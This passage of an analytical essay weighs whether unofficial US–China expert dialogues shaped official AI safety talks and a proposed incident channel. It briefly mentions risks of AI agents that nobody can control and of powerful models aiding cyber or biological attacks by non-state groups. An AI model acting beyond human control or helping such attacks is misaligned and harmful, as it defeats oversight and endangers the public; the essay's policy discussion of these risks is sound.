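Bessent said the official talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Unofficial groups had already discussed these risks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams talked about loss of control and misuse by non-state groups in Munich in February 2026. The IDAIS scientists warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks by small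 groups in London in April, less than a month before Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The timing makes it possible that the statement from London had some influence, but fear of hacking is a simpler explanation. That spring Anthropic had kept a powerful model called Mythos from public release because it feared that hackers would exploit it. The Treasury secretary, who is responsible for the safety of American banks, had reason to worry about that even without the statement. The Hugging Face attack then gave both governments a strong reason to want an incident channel.

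The two governments put AI safety inside their trade consultations, which is some evidence that the unofficial dialogues did not influence the official talks. The IDAIS scientists had wanted safety kept apart from competition. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, a member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in May that dealing with chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Kimmel also wants export controls to stay in economic talks.

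Private experts may have had more effect on Beijing's side, where several of them advise officials. Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Almost any hotline would have these, so their presence in the final version would be weak evidence that the experts influenced it. Qi Haotian, another member of the Chinese team, made a more unusual proposal for a standard incident message and no argument about blame during the crisis. If the two governments adopt those details, there will be much stronger evidence that the Track II participants influenced them.
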